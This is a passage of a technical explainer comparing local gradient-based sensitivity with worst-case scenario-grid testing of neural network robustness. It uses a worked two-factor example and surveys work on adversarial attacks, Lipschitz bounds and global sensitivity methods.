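# Local sensitivity and worst-case grid testing of neural network robustness

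## What do local sensitivity and worst-case grid testing each measure?

Robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change, for example when a camera blurs or tilts a photograph or a user misspells a question. Engineers have two broad ways to test how a neural network responds to such changes. They can compute the derivatives of the network's output at one input, which give its local sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes very slightly. Or they can run the network on many altered versions of the input, including large and combined changes, and keep the worst result. This is called worst-case grid testing when the altered versions come from a fixed list of combinations.

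The two methods measure different things, so they can give opposite results for the same network at the same input even when both are correct.

### The network as a function

A network that sorts images into classes is a function. It takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, work with differences between these scores, and one such difference is the basic quantity in robustness testing. The *margin* is the score of the correct answer minus the best score of any other answer:

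m(x) = f_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x)

where f_i(x) is the score of class i and y is the correct class. The model fails when the margin is zero or less. (Raghunathan and colleagues subtract the other way round, so in their formulas a positive value is a failure.) A margin carries more information than a mark of right or wrong: inputs with margins of 0.9 and 0.01 both count as correct, but the second has almost no room left.

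The *gradient* of the margin, ∇m(x), is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input value. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026), a review of engineering simulations, likewise defines local sensitivity as the partial derivative of an output with respect to one parameter, evaluated at one nominal point. For several outputs, the table of all their partial derivatives is called the Jacobian.

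The *perturbation set* contains every input change that a test allows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allow any change that alters each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allow rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels on small images. Three numbers (one angle and two shifts) describe each of these combined changes, instead of thousands of pixel values.

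A model's *response surface* is its output or margin as a function of such strengths. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, plotted these surfaces for rendered objects seen from different camera angles. For a teapot, a small change of angle reduced the confidence of InceptionV3, an image classifier, from 100% to almost zero. They also found what they call "traps", small regions where the network fails, surrounded by regions where it is very confident.

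Testers can take both measures on the same surface. Engstrom and colleagues built their rotations and shifts from differentiable operations, so they could compute gradients with respect to the angle and the shifts as well as run the network at any chosen combination. Written formally, the two questions are:

- Local sensitivity: what is ∇m(x)?
- Worst case: what is the minimum of m(x + δ) over all changes δ in the perturbation set?

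For rotations and similar changes, the transformed image replaces x + δ. Local sensitivity is a set of slopes at one point, while the worst case is a single number, the minimum over the whole set of changes. A grid checks only finitely many points in that set, so the lowest value it finds is never below the true minimum.

### A worked example

Take two changes to an image, say blur and rotation, with strengths a and b. Each strength runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the strongest change allowed). Suppose the margin is

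m(a, b) = 1 − 0.1a − 0.1b − 4 max(0, a + b − 1.2)

The last term is zero until the two strengths add up to 1.2. Beyond that line the margin falls steeply.

At the origin, where the image is unchanged, the margin is 1 and the gradient is (−0.1, −0.1). The first-order estimate assumes the margin keeps changing at that rate, which gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 at (1, 1). Each change alone at full strength leaves a margin of 0.9, matching the first-order estimate, but both together at full strength leave a margin of −2.4.

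A grid with the levels 0, 0.5 and 1 for each strength has nine points:

| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.35 |
| a = 1 | 0.90 | −0.35 | −2.40 |

Three of the nine grid points fail. The margin reaches zero where a + b is about 1.41, and the triangle beyond that line covers about 17% of the square. The share of grid points that fail, 33%, is nearly twice as large because eight of the nine points lie on the edge of the square, so it is not a reliable estimate of how common failures are.

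Why is the first-order estimate so far out? Raghunathan and colleagues write down an exact identity that makes the reason visible: the margin at the far point equals the margin at the start plus the gradient accumulated along the whole line between them. On the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the slope is −0.2 for the first 60% of the way and −8.2 for the remaining 40%. That gives 1 − 0.12 − 3.28 = −2.4. The first-order estimate applies the slope of −0.2 to the entire journey. (Using the steepest slope anywhere in the region, a local Lipschitz constant, would err on the side of caution instead.)

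Computing second derivatives too would not help in this case, although curvature often indicates that a slope is about to change. The surface is a flat plane wherever a + b is below 1.2, so all second and higher derivatives at the origin are zero, and a Taylor expansion of any order returns 0.8. Barbedienne and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem, in which a derivative of zero cannot distinguish a local minimum from an inflection point. Higher derivatives can sometimes distinguish those two.

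The example is much simpler than a real response surface, but many networks have kinks like the one in it. These networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which compute max(0, z), a function with a kink at z = 0.

### Small or large, single or joint, average or worst

A gradient and a worst-case grid usually differ in three respects. Discussions of robustness often conflate these, although a tester can choose each one separately.

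**Small and large changes.** A derivative describes vanishingly small changes, and whether it also describes a given finite change depends on the network. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which analyses one variant of the attention layer in transformers, argues that first-order effects dominate for attacks limited to 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range, but presents its results as local characterisations rather than global guarantees. Raghunathan and colleagues give a reason for more caution. Some defences train a network to have small gradients at its training points, and this can bend the surface sharply right beside those points, which makes the linear approximation useless even for modest changes. So no fixed size counts as small. In the worked example, the derivative describes a step of 0.5 in each strength from the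 origin well, but not a step of 0.1 in each from (0.6, 0.6).

**Single versus joint changes.** Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, group derivative methods that move one factor at a time with one-at-a-time tests, which change one factor by a finite step while the others stay at their starting values. However, a gradient can also be used to predict the effect of a joint change by adding the separate effects. This prediction omits the interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect and that sum. In the worked example, the separate effects add up to −0.2 and the joint effect is −3.4, so the interaction is −3.2 on the margin scale.

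Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how little one-at-a-time testing covers. If each factor is moved in turn from the centre of a cube to its limit, the points reached are on the faces, never at the corners, and they all lie on a ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, but about 0.25% of it in ten. The two-strength example starts from a corner of the square but has the same problem, because one-at-a-time tests run along two edges, where the margin never drops below 0.9.

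One-at-a-time tests can also use larger, finite changes, and they can be used to find failures instead of averaging over them. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), the experimenters took correctly classified poses of three-dimensional objects, drew 100 new values for one pose parameter while holding the others constant, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The smallest such rotation was about 8 degrees.

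Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions such as fog and motion blur, and adversarial robustness as worst-case accuracy over small changes tailored to the classifier. Both definitions are reasonable, but they differ in both the kind of change and how results are summarised. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, a reader cannot tell which difference is responsible. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure the average stability of predictions under small changes not tailored to the classifier, which helps separate the effects of these two differences.

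Testers have to choose between measuring the average and the worst case even very close to the input. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning, gives both results for a smooth function h. Random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction gives the output a variance of about σ²‖∇h‖², while the largest increase within a radius ρ is about ρ‖∇h‖. Both depend on the length of the gradient, ‖∇h‖, so for small changes a tester can calculate one from the other.

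This link does not hold for large changes. If every combination in the worked example is equally likely, the average margin over the square is about 0.56, but the worst-case margin is −2.4. Engstrom and colleagues measured a similar gap in a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier labeled 93% of unmodified test images correctly and 61% after a random rotation and shift. When they used a grid search to find the worst combination for each image, accuracy fell to 3%.

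*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard between the two, in which an input counts as a failure only if more than a chosen share ρ of its perturbations cause an error. About 17% of the square fails in the worked example, so it passes with ρ at 0.2 but not at 0.1. The paper argues that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Unlike a worst-case result, this looser standard requires an assumption about how likely each perturbation is. If blur and rotation tended to occur together, the failing corner would get more weight and 17% would be the wrong figure.

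### "Gradient-based" does not mean "local"

Attacks that use gradients cause much of the confusion between the two measures. The best-known simple one is the fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It moves every pixel by ε in the direction that should increase the loss, according to the gradient. The loss is a training score that is typically high when the margin is low. Mądry and colleagues treat this method as a one-step attempt to find the worst point in the perturbation set. Their attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. After each step, it moves the input back into the perturbation set if it has left, then recomputes the gradient.

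This first-order search uses local information at every step, but its result is the network's output at a point that may be far from the start. Mądry and colleagues found harmful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so nobody could have found them from that gradient alone. The overall match with that gradient worsened as the allowed changes grew larger.

Running the network after even a single gradient step differs from making a first-order estimate with the same gradient. In the worked example, both entries of the gradient at the origin are negative, so a full-length signed step that lowers the margin lands on (1, 1). Extrapolating the gradient to that point gives a margin of 0.8, while running the network there gives −2.4.

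The search can also stall. If the term −0.1b in the example becomes +0.1b, so that b on its own raises the margin slightly, a search from the origin raises a and keeps b at zero. It stops at (1, 0) with a margin of 0.9, although the margin at (1, 1) is −2.2. A grid that includes the corner (1, 1) finds the failure, and so would a gradient search that started near it. This is one reason Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from many random points, up to 100,000 for a single image.

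Saltelli and colleagues make the same distinction. They count some derivative-based methods as global because those methods sample derivatives at many locations. A measure is local only if all its information comes from one point.

### Why a tester might want each

The most obvious argument for local sensitivity is that it takes little computation. Barbedienne and colleagues count p + 1 model runs for a full set of local sensitivities to p parameters, or 2p with a more accurate scheme. Neural networks usually need even less computation, because backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, gives the whole gradient of the margin efficiently. A full grid with N levels for each of n factors needs N^n runs, as Hamdi and Ghanem point out for their surfaces. With ten factors at three levels each, the grid takes 59,049 runs per input, while the simplest estimate of the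 slopes takes 11.

Local sensitivity and grid testing are complementary for diagnosis. The gradient has an entry for each input variable, so an engineer can rank the pixels or factors by how much the margin depends on them at that point and act on the ranking. Grid testing finds specific inputs on which the model fails. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, suggests keeping the combinations of factors that cause failures as regression tests for later versions.

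An engineer deciding whether to approve a model for use needs to know whether any allowed change breaks it. The engineer can't determine this from the gradient at the unchanged input without knowing something else about the surface, or from an average failure rate. Wan and Wang warn that a low overall failure rate can hide weakness spread over many requests, each of which fails under only a few combinations. A single wrong answer on a grid is enough to show that the model is not robust over the perturbation set, but nine passing points establish only that those nine combinations pass. Even those passes matter only to the extent that the perturbation set resembles the inputs the model will receive in use, which is the problem of distribution shift.

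## How is local sensitivity measured, and how far can it be extrapolated?

A gradient describes how the margin changes very close to one input. To extrapolate to a larger change in the input, a tester needs a bound on how much the gradient can vary along the way. How far the tester can extrapolate depends on how tight that bound is and how much computation it takes to find.

### Gradients, Jacobians and finite differences

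The Jacobian of a classifier has one row per class and one column per input value. Each row is the gradient of one class's score, so the gradient of the margin is the row for the correct class minus the row for the highest-scoring other class. Each column shows how all the scores respond to one input value, and engineers can rank pixels by the norms of their columns.

Column norms are an imperfect guide to failure because they include score changes that do not affect the prediction. If brightening one pixel raises all three scores of a three-class network at a rate of 5, the column is (5, 5, 5) and its norm is about 8.7, but the margin does not change. The gradient of the margin excludes such shared changes, but it jumps whenever a different class becomes the closest rival, so the margin can have kinks even if every score is smooth.

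The simplest way to estimate a derivative is by finite differences. The tester runs the model, changes one input value by a small step h, runs it again and divides the change in output by h. Doing this for p input values takes p + 1 runs, so a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, needs 3,073 runs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,529. If the tester steps both ways from the starting value, the error for a smooth function shrinks with h² instead of h. Backpropagation avoids these repeated runs, but finite differences are still useful when the tester can only query the model, or when the alteration (file compression, for instance) has no usable derivative.

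At a kink, the measured slope depends on the method. In the two-strength example, the point (0.6, 0.6) lies exactly on the line where the margin starts to fall steeply. A small step up in a gives a slope of −4.1, a small step down gives −0.1, and the two-sided scheme gives −2.1, a slope that the surface has nowhere. Backpropagation can give a wrong slope even where the function has no kink. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, write the function that returns its input unchanged as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the software library PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of a ReLU at its kink to zero.

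Jordan and Dimakis also show that such errors are very unusual. For all ReLU networks except those whose weights lie in a set of measure zero, backpropagation returns a member of the *generalised Jacobian*, which contains every slope found arbitrarily close to a point and all weighted averages of those slopes.

### The first-order estimate of the worst change

Suppose a test allows any change δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. The first-order estimate of the margin after the change is m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ, so the most harmful change is the one that makes the last term as negative as possible. The lowest value that term can take is

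−ε ‖∇m(x)‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the *dual norm*, the largest value of v·∇m(x) over all changes v of size 1. What this means in practice depends on how the test measures size. If it limits each pixel separately, every pixel can move by the full ε against its own slope, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. (This is the step that the fast gradient sign method takes.) If the test limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the gradient. If it limits the total change over all pixels, the best use of the budget is to spend it on the most sensitive pixel, so the dual norm is the largest entry.

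The estimate depends heavily on which norm limits the perturbation. For an image of 3,072 values where every entry of the gradient is 0.001 and ε is 8/255, the estimated fall in the margin is about 0.096 under the per-pixel limit, 0.0017 under the Euclidean limit and 0.00003 under the limit on total change. Saying that a network has a small gradient therefore means little unless the tester names the norm.

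Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives a first-order estimate of the distance to failure. In the two-strength example with a separate limit on each strength, the margin is 1 and the dual norm is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the estimated failure point is strength 1 / 0.2 = 5, five times the strongest change allowed.

### The remainder, and why kinks matter

The error in the first-order estimate is called the remainder. On a smooth surface, a tester can bound it with a limit K on how fast the gradient changes with distance. At distance s from the start, the slope in any direction differs from its starting value by at most Ks. Adding up this difference from 0 to ε gives ½Kε², so

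m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖\* − ½Kε²

Doubling the change doubles the first-order term but quadruples the allowance for curvature. With the example's margin of 1 and dual norm of 0.2, the right-hand side reaches zero at a change of about 1.23 if K is 1, and about 0.43 if K is 10.

A piecewise linear network has no such K because its gradient can jump where two linear pieces meet. In the example, the gradient jumps from (−0.1, −0.1) to (−4.1, −4.1), so its rate of change has no finite bound.

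An engineer could round off the kink by replacing max(0, z) with the smooth function log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which follows it more closely as β grows. The rounded network has a curvature limit, but one too large to be of much use. With β at 100, the margin differs from the original by less than 0.03 anywhere on the square, and the curvature limit is 400, so the formula guarantees safety only up to strength 0.07. With β at 1,000, the guarantee shrinks to 0.02, although the real point of failure has hardly moved.

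Between kinks, however, the remainder of a piecewise linear network is zero, so the first-order estimate in the example is exact until both strengths reach 0.6. How far a gradient can be extrapolated in these networks depends on the distance to the next important kink and how much the slope changes there, and the gradient contains neither number.

### Bounding large changes with a Lipschitz constant

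Jordan and Dimakis define the local Lipschitz constant over a region as the largest value of |m(u) − m(v)| / ‖u − v‖ for any two different points u and v in it. They prove that for any function with a finite constant, smooth or not, this equals the largest dual norm of any slope in the region, if the generalised Jacobian supplies the slopes at kinks. If L is this constant, then

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖

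for every change that stays inside the region, as long as the region has no gaps or dents (a ball or a box will do). The model can't fail closer than m(x)/L. Nothing in this argument requires the change to be small, and it needs no curvature limit.

The bound is conservative because it treats the steepest slope in the region as if it applied from the start. In the example, the steepest slope with both strengths rising together is 8.2, so the guarantee covers strengths only up to 1/8.2, or about 0.12. Failure begins at about 0.71, while the first-order estimate is 5.

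A tester can often improve on this guarantee by choosing a smaller region. If the region stops at strength 0.6, the steepest slope inside it is 0.2, and the same formula proves that the margin stays at or above 0.88 throughout. The tester can try several region sizes and keep the best guarantee, but each size requires a new Lipschitz constant.

### How hard is it to find the steepest slope?

Earlier work showed that computing that constant exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks when distance is Euclidean, so no known algorithm handles every case in reasonable time. Jordan and Dimakis prove that approximating it is also hard. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

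*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that for three-layer networks, even guaranteeing an estimate of the Lipschitz constant to within any factor is NP-hard. The reason is that a network can be built whose slope is zero everywhere exactly when a hard problem has no solution. An estimate within any factor of zero must itself be zero, so it would reveal whether the problem has a solution. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for ordinary two-layer networks, brute-force methods, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, are already about as fast as the same hypothesis permits. The running time of a full grid test grows in the same way. Computing a gradient takes far less work, but much of that advantage disappears if the tester also needs the Lipschitz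 constant to extrapolate safely.

Working with one or two strengths instead of thousands of pixels does not necessarily avoid the problem. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant remains hard to compute, and hard to approximate closely, for a deep ReLU network with a single input. Its building block is ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1), a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Chaining ten of these, with each output becoming the next input, produces a graph with 1,024 straight pieces, each with a slope of 1,024 or −1,024, so a gradient at one point is valid for at most a thousandth of the range.

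Restricting the design of the network helps only in some cases. An input-convex network has a bowl-shaped output, so a descent method can't get stuck in a false minimum. For these networks, *Parameterized Complexity* gives an efficient algorithm for computing the Lipschitz constant when the test limits the total change across inputs. When the test limits each input separately, the exponential part of the running time depends only on the number of inputs. With Euclidean distance, however, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, show that deciding whether the constant exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete even with one hidden layer. If an engineer could build the margin itself as an input-convex network, finding its lowest value would be easy, but finding its steepest Euclidean slope could still be hard.

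These results concern the worst network that someone could construct. Trained networks may be easier, and exact computation is possible for small ones. Jordan and Dimakis's program LipMIP gives every ReLU a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active. Each consistent pattern of values determines one slope, and a standard optimiser searches the patterns for the steepest. They used LipMIP to check other methods on a network with 60 hidden ReLUs that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, and on a slightly larger network with ten inputs and artificial data.

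| Method | Result | Error, digits | Error, artificial data | Time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of many sampled gradients | Lower bound | −42% | −33% | 0.33 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 0% | 69 s |
| LipLP (LipMIP with fractional answers allowed) | Upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.23 s |
| FastLip | Upper bound | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% | 21 s |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +213% | +997% | Under 0.001 s |

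The direction of the error matters more than its size. A tester who took the sampled value for the true constant on the digits network would claim a safe distance about 1.7 times too long. The product of layer norms never overstates the safe distance, but it shortens it by a factor of about 3 on the digits and 11 on the artificial data. It is loose because it assumes that each layer stretches its input in the direction that the next layer stretches most. If one layer multiplies two values by 10 and 0.1, and the next by 0.1 and 10, the product of the norms is 100, although the two layers together leave the values unchanged. No upper bound in the table is best overall, since LipSDP is among the loosest on one network and the tightest on the other.

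More recent methods aim to compute local bounds without excessive computation. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound and provide a test that can confirm when it is exact. Their optimisation problem becomes intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) calculates, layer by layer, which values can arise from inputs in the region, and uses them to narrow the range of possible slopes for each unit. For example, a ReLU that can receive only positive values has a slope of exactly 1. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still describes a trade-off between speed, tightness and scale. Layer-by-layer norms are quick to compute but can be loose; CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled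 slopes, scales well but doesn't give a proof; and the methods with strong guarantees take far more computation.

### Changing one factor at a time

Engineers in other fields have argued for years about a related shortcut, varying one factor at a time. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, introduced the argument about a ball inside a cube as a proof that this shortcut explores the range of inputs inefficiently. American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* calculates the fraction of the cube that the ball fills in one, two and three dimensions. For n factors, the fraction is π^(n/2) / (2^n Γ(n/2 + 1)), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions.

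| Factors | Ball's share of the cube | Distance from centre to corner (face = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 52% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 16% | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.16 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 4.47 |

The ball's share of the cube shrinks rapidly as n grows because the ball leaves the corners empty, and the cube has 2^n corners. Saltelli (2016) concludes that a ten-factor analysis of this kind amounts to "a state of total blindness" about what the model does when all its inputs can vary.

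Unexplored volume can't be a decisive objection to one-at-a-time tests on its own, because any finite set of points has zero volume, including a grid of 59,049 of them. The tester needs to be able to infer the untested combinations from the tested ones. If the effects of the factors are additive, one-at-a-time tests with enough levels are sufficient, even when the individual effects are curved. But these tests can't reveal whether the effects are additive. The volume argument is best read as a measure of how much a tester leaves unchecked by assuming that they are.

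Saltelli and colleagues point out that a partial derivative depends on where it is taken. If factors interact, the derivative for one depends on the values of the others, and if the response is curved, it also depends on the factor's own value. Their review of 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas found that 42% failed to explore the range of inputs properly. Those papers are about simulation and other mathematical models in general, so the figure isn't an estimate for neural network testing.

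Saltelli and colleagues also suggest why analysts keep varying one factor at a time. When only one factor changes, the analyst knows what caused the change in output. Changing many at once makes a simulation more likely to crash and may produce an inconveniently wide spread of results. The first reason applies equally to neural networks, but the risk of a crash is a weaker excuse there because a tester is looking for failures.

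### Measures that sample the whole range

The Morris method changes one factor at a time from many starting points. As Barbedienne and colleagues describe it, the analyst draws r random starting points, moves each of the p factors by a fixed step from each point, and divides the change in output by the step to get an *elementary effect*. The mean of the absolute values of a factor's elementary effects measures its overall influence, and the standard deviation of the effects indicates whether that influence varies between starting points. The method takes r(p + 1) runs, or 220 for ten factors and 20 starting points.

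The method works well on the two-strength example. The nine-point grid from the first section has six steps in a, each half a unit long, with effects of −0.1 (three times), −2.5 (twice) and −4.1. The mean absolute effect is about 1.6, compared with 0.1 for the gradient at the origin, and the standard deviation is about as large as the mean. An analyst would conclude that the effect of blur depends on something else, but the method can't show whether curvature or interaction is responsible.

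Derivative-based global measures replace the steps with derivatives and average their absolute values or squares over the whole range. In the example, about a third of the square lies on the steep side of the kink, so the squared derivative with respect to a averages about 5.4, compared with 0.01 at the origin.

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output instead. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, gives the two standard formulas for a factor X_i and output Y:

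- First-order index: S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)
- Total index: T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all factors except X_i]) / Var(Y)

S_i is the share of the variance that factor i explains alone, and T_i also includes every interaction involving that factor. The usual design needs N(p + 2) runs for samples of size N. If all combinations in the example are equally likely, blur and rotation each explain about 35% of the variance in the margin and their interaction explains the other 29%, so T_i is about 65% for each. Local analysis at the origin does not detect that interaction. The formulas assume that the factors vary independently, which would be wrong if shaky cameras produced blur and rotation together.

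### Why a rare failure can escape these measures

All these measures are averages, and a failure in a small enough corner of the range barely affects an average. If the kink in the example moves from a + b = 1.2 to 1.9 and the steepness increases from 4 to 20, blur and rotation at full strength give a margin of −1.2, a clear failure, but only about 0.18% of the square fails. The average margin is 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so someone who saw only those two numbers would think the model was far from failing.

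An analyst would still have reason for suspicion here from the exact Sobol indices, because the interaction accounts for about 52% of the (small) variance. If we move the kink again, to 1.99, and raise the steepness to 200, the margin in the corner is still −1.2, but the interaction's share drops to about 2%, low enough for an analyst to dismiss.

The average squared derivative does better, staying at about 2 in both cases because the extra steepness makes up for the smaller area. But an analyst has to estimate it from samples, and in the second case only one point in 20,000 lies on the steep side. A thousand random points would miss the steep side about 95% of the time and give an estimate of 0.01. Fitting a surrogate model to the samples would not help, because it cannot reproduce a steep side that none of the samples came near.

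Structural engineers have long had to deal with rare failures, and they have a more suitable form of sensitivity. Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, study the probability F that a response Y exceeds a threshold y, and how F changes with a design parameter α. They prove that

∂F/∂α = p(Y = y) × E[G | Y = y]

where p(Y = y) is the probability density of the response at the threshold and G is the derivative of the response with respect to α. The gradients that matter are the ones on the boundary of failure, wherever that is, and the gradient at the normal operating point has no special role. In the original two-strength example, suppose an engineer could adjust the steepness of 4. The margin at the origin does not depend on it at all, so its local sensitivity there is zero. Yet raising it from 4 to 5 increases the failing share of the square from about 17%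 to about 20%.

An engineer needs samples close to the boundary to use the formula. Au and Cao get them with Subset Simulation, which moves in stages from common outcomes towards rarer and worse ones. Their examples are buildings and foundation piles, not neural networks, but measuring a network's sensitivity to failure should also require searching for failures first.

### Where local measures do well

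The sampling methods above are practical for ten factors. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, Morris screening with ten starting points would take about 1.5 million runs, and Sobol indices with samples of 1,000 would take about 150 million. Backpropagation computes the sensitivity to every pixel value in one forward and one backward pass, which makes it by far the most practical way to find which of thousands of inputs matter near a particular image.

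Engineers can also train a network so that its gradients reach further, by adding a penalty to the training loss ℓ. Jacobian regularisation penalises the squared entries of the Jacobian at the training inputs. This makes the slopes there smaller without doing anything directly to keep them constant nearby, which is how a network can end up with the sharp bends that Raghunathan and colleagues warned about. (Gradient masking is the extreme case.) Curvature regularisation compares the gradient at an input with the gradient a short step away and penalises the difference. Local-linearity regularisation is aimed most directly at extrapolation, since it penalises the largest error of the first-order estimate anywhere within the allowed distance:

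γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ|

If a tester calculates the same quantity, γ, for the margin, then the margin can't fall below m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖\* − γ, even for kinked networks. In the two-strength example, γ is zero for changes up to 0.6. For changes up to 1, γ is 3.2 and the bound is 1 − 0.2 − 3.2 = −2.4, which is exactly the true worst case.

Exact measurements of how training affects the Lipschitz constant come from small networks. Jordan and Dimakis trained one network design on artificial data with several penalties and tracked the true constant. It rose during training under every scheme. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method kept it lowest. To their surprise, the common practice of penalising large weights made it higher than using no penalty. The guaranteed distance depends on the ratio of the margin to the constant, and training usually raises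 the margin too, so a higher constant isn't always bad. A low constant also doesn't prove that the network is nearly linear.

A tester can check linearity at one point with little computation by taking the most harmful step according to the gradient, running the network there and comparing the result with the linear estimate. A large gap, like the one between 0.8 and −2.4 in the example, proves that the estimate fails within the allowed changes, but a small gap shows only that it is accurate for that step. Finding γ requires searching all the allowed changes for the one where the linear estimate is most wrong, which is a worst-case search, just like looking for the lowest margin.

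## How is a scenario grid built and searched?

A scenario grid is the fixed list of combinations that a worst-case grid test runs. The difficult parts are choosing the combinations and finding a substitute when the list is too long to run.

### Factors, ranges and levels

The tester first chooses factors, which are changes that must leave the correct answer the same. For questions about images, Wan and Wang use five changes to the picture (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and five to the wording (typos, keyboard slips, character confusions typical of text-scanning software, spacing and letter case). Their program never edits negations, numbers, question words or words shorter than four characters, because editing them could change the question's meaning.

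The range of each factor should come from the conditions of use, so that testing neither turns up failures no user will meet nor leaves out conditions that users will. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) give the example of a camera whose focal range limits how much zoom is worth testing. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) keep Engstrom and colleagues' limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels because they want changes that would not alter the label a person gives.

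Most factors are continuous, so the tester has to pick a few levels for each. Zero should be one of them, because otherwise the grid never tests one factor without the others. When a change is partly random, its level doesn't fully determine the edit. Wan and Wang draw new random edits for each level, so a question at the highest level of typos may not contain the typos from the level below, and one level may brighten a photograph that the next level darkens. Some of their edits change nothing, for example when a short question has no word to misspell. The 661,500 tests they list for each model include only 384,069 distinct inputs.

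The order of the changes can matter too. Blurring a photograph smooths away noise that was added earlier, but noise added afterward stays sharp. A tester either fixes one order or treats the order as another factor.

### Why the worst result comes before the average

Once every combination has a result for every input, the tester takes the worst result for each input and only then averages over the inputs. Reversing those two steps can hide most of the failures, as in this made-up grid of five images and four conditions:

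| | Blur + tilt | Blur + noise | Tilt + glare | Noise + glare | All four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Image 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Image 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Image 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Image 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

A tester who averages over images first sees 80% everywhere and reports a worst condition of 80%. The grid accuracy, the share of images that survive every condition, is 20%. If image 1 had been the one to fail each time, both figures would be 80%. In general, if condition j has accuracy a_j, then

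max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − a_j)) ≤ grid accuracy ≤ smallest a_j

and the averages alone can't narrow it down further.

This range becomes very wide when the grid has many conditions. Wan and Wang took 540 questions that one model, Qwen2.5-VL, had answered correctly in their original form and under every image-only and text-only change. They then tested each question under 400 combined image and text changes. The model failed 0.51% of these runs, or about two per question. That average is compatible with a grid accuracy anywhere from zero to 99.5%, and the measured grid accuracy was 71%.

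### The number of runs

A grid of n factors with N levels each takes N^n runs per test input, so the total is N^n times the number of test inputs. The table below assumes six levels per factor (zero and five strengths), 10,000 test images and 1,000 runs per second.

| Factors | Grid points | Points with at most two changes active | Time for the full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 91 | 36 minutes |
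| 4 | 1,296 | 171 | 3.6 hours |
| 6 | 46,656 | 406 | 5.4 days |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 1,176 | 19 years |

A tester who only wants the grid accuracy can stop testing an input at its first failure. This saves a lot of work on a fragile model but very little on a robust one, because most inputs still have to be tested on almost the whole grid. A tester who stops early also doesn't learn the input's worst margin or which other combinations fail.

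### Is the grid fine enough?

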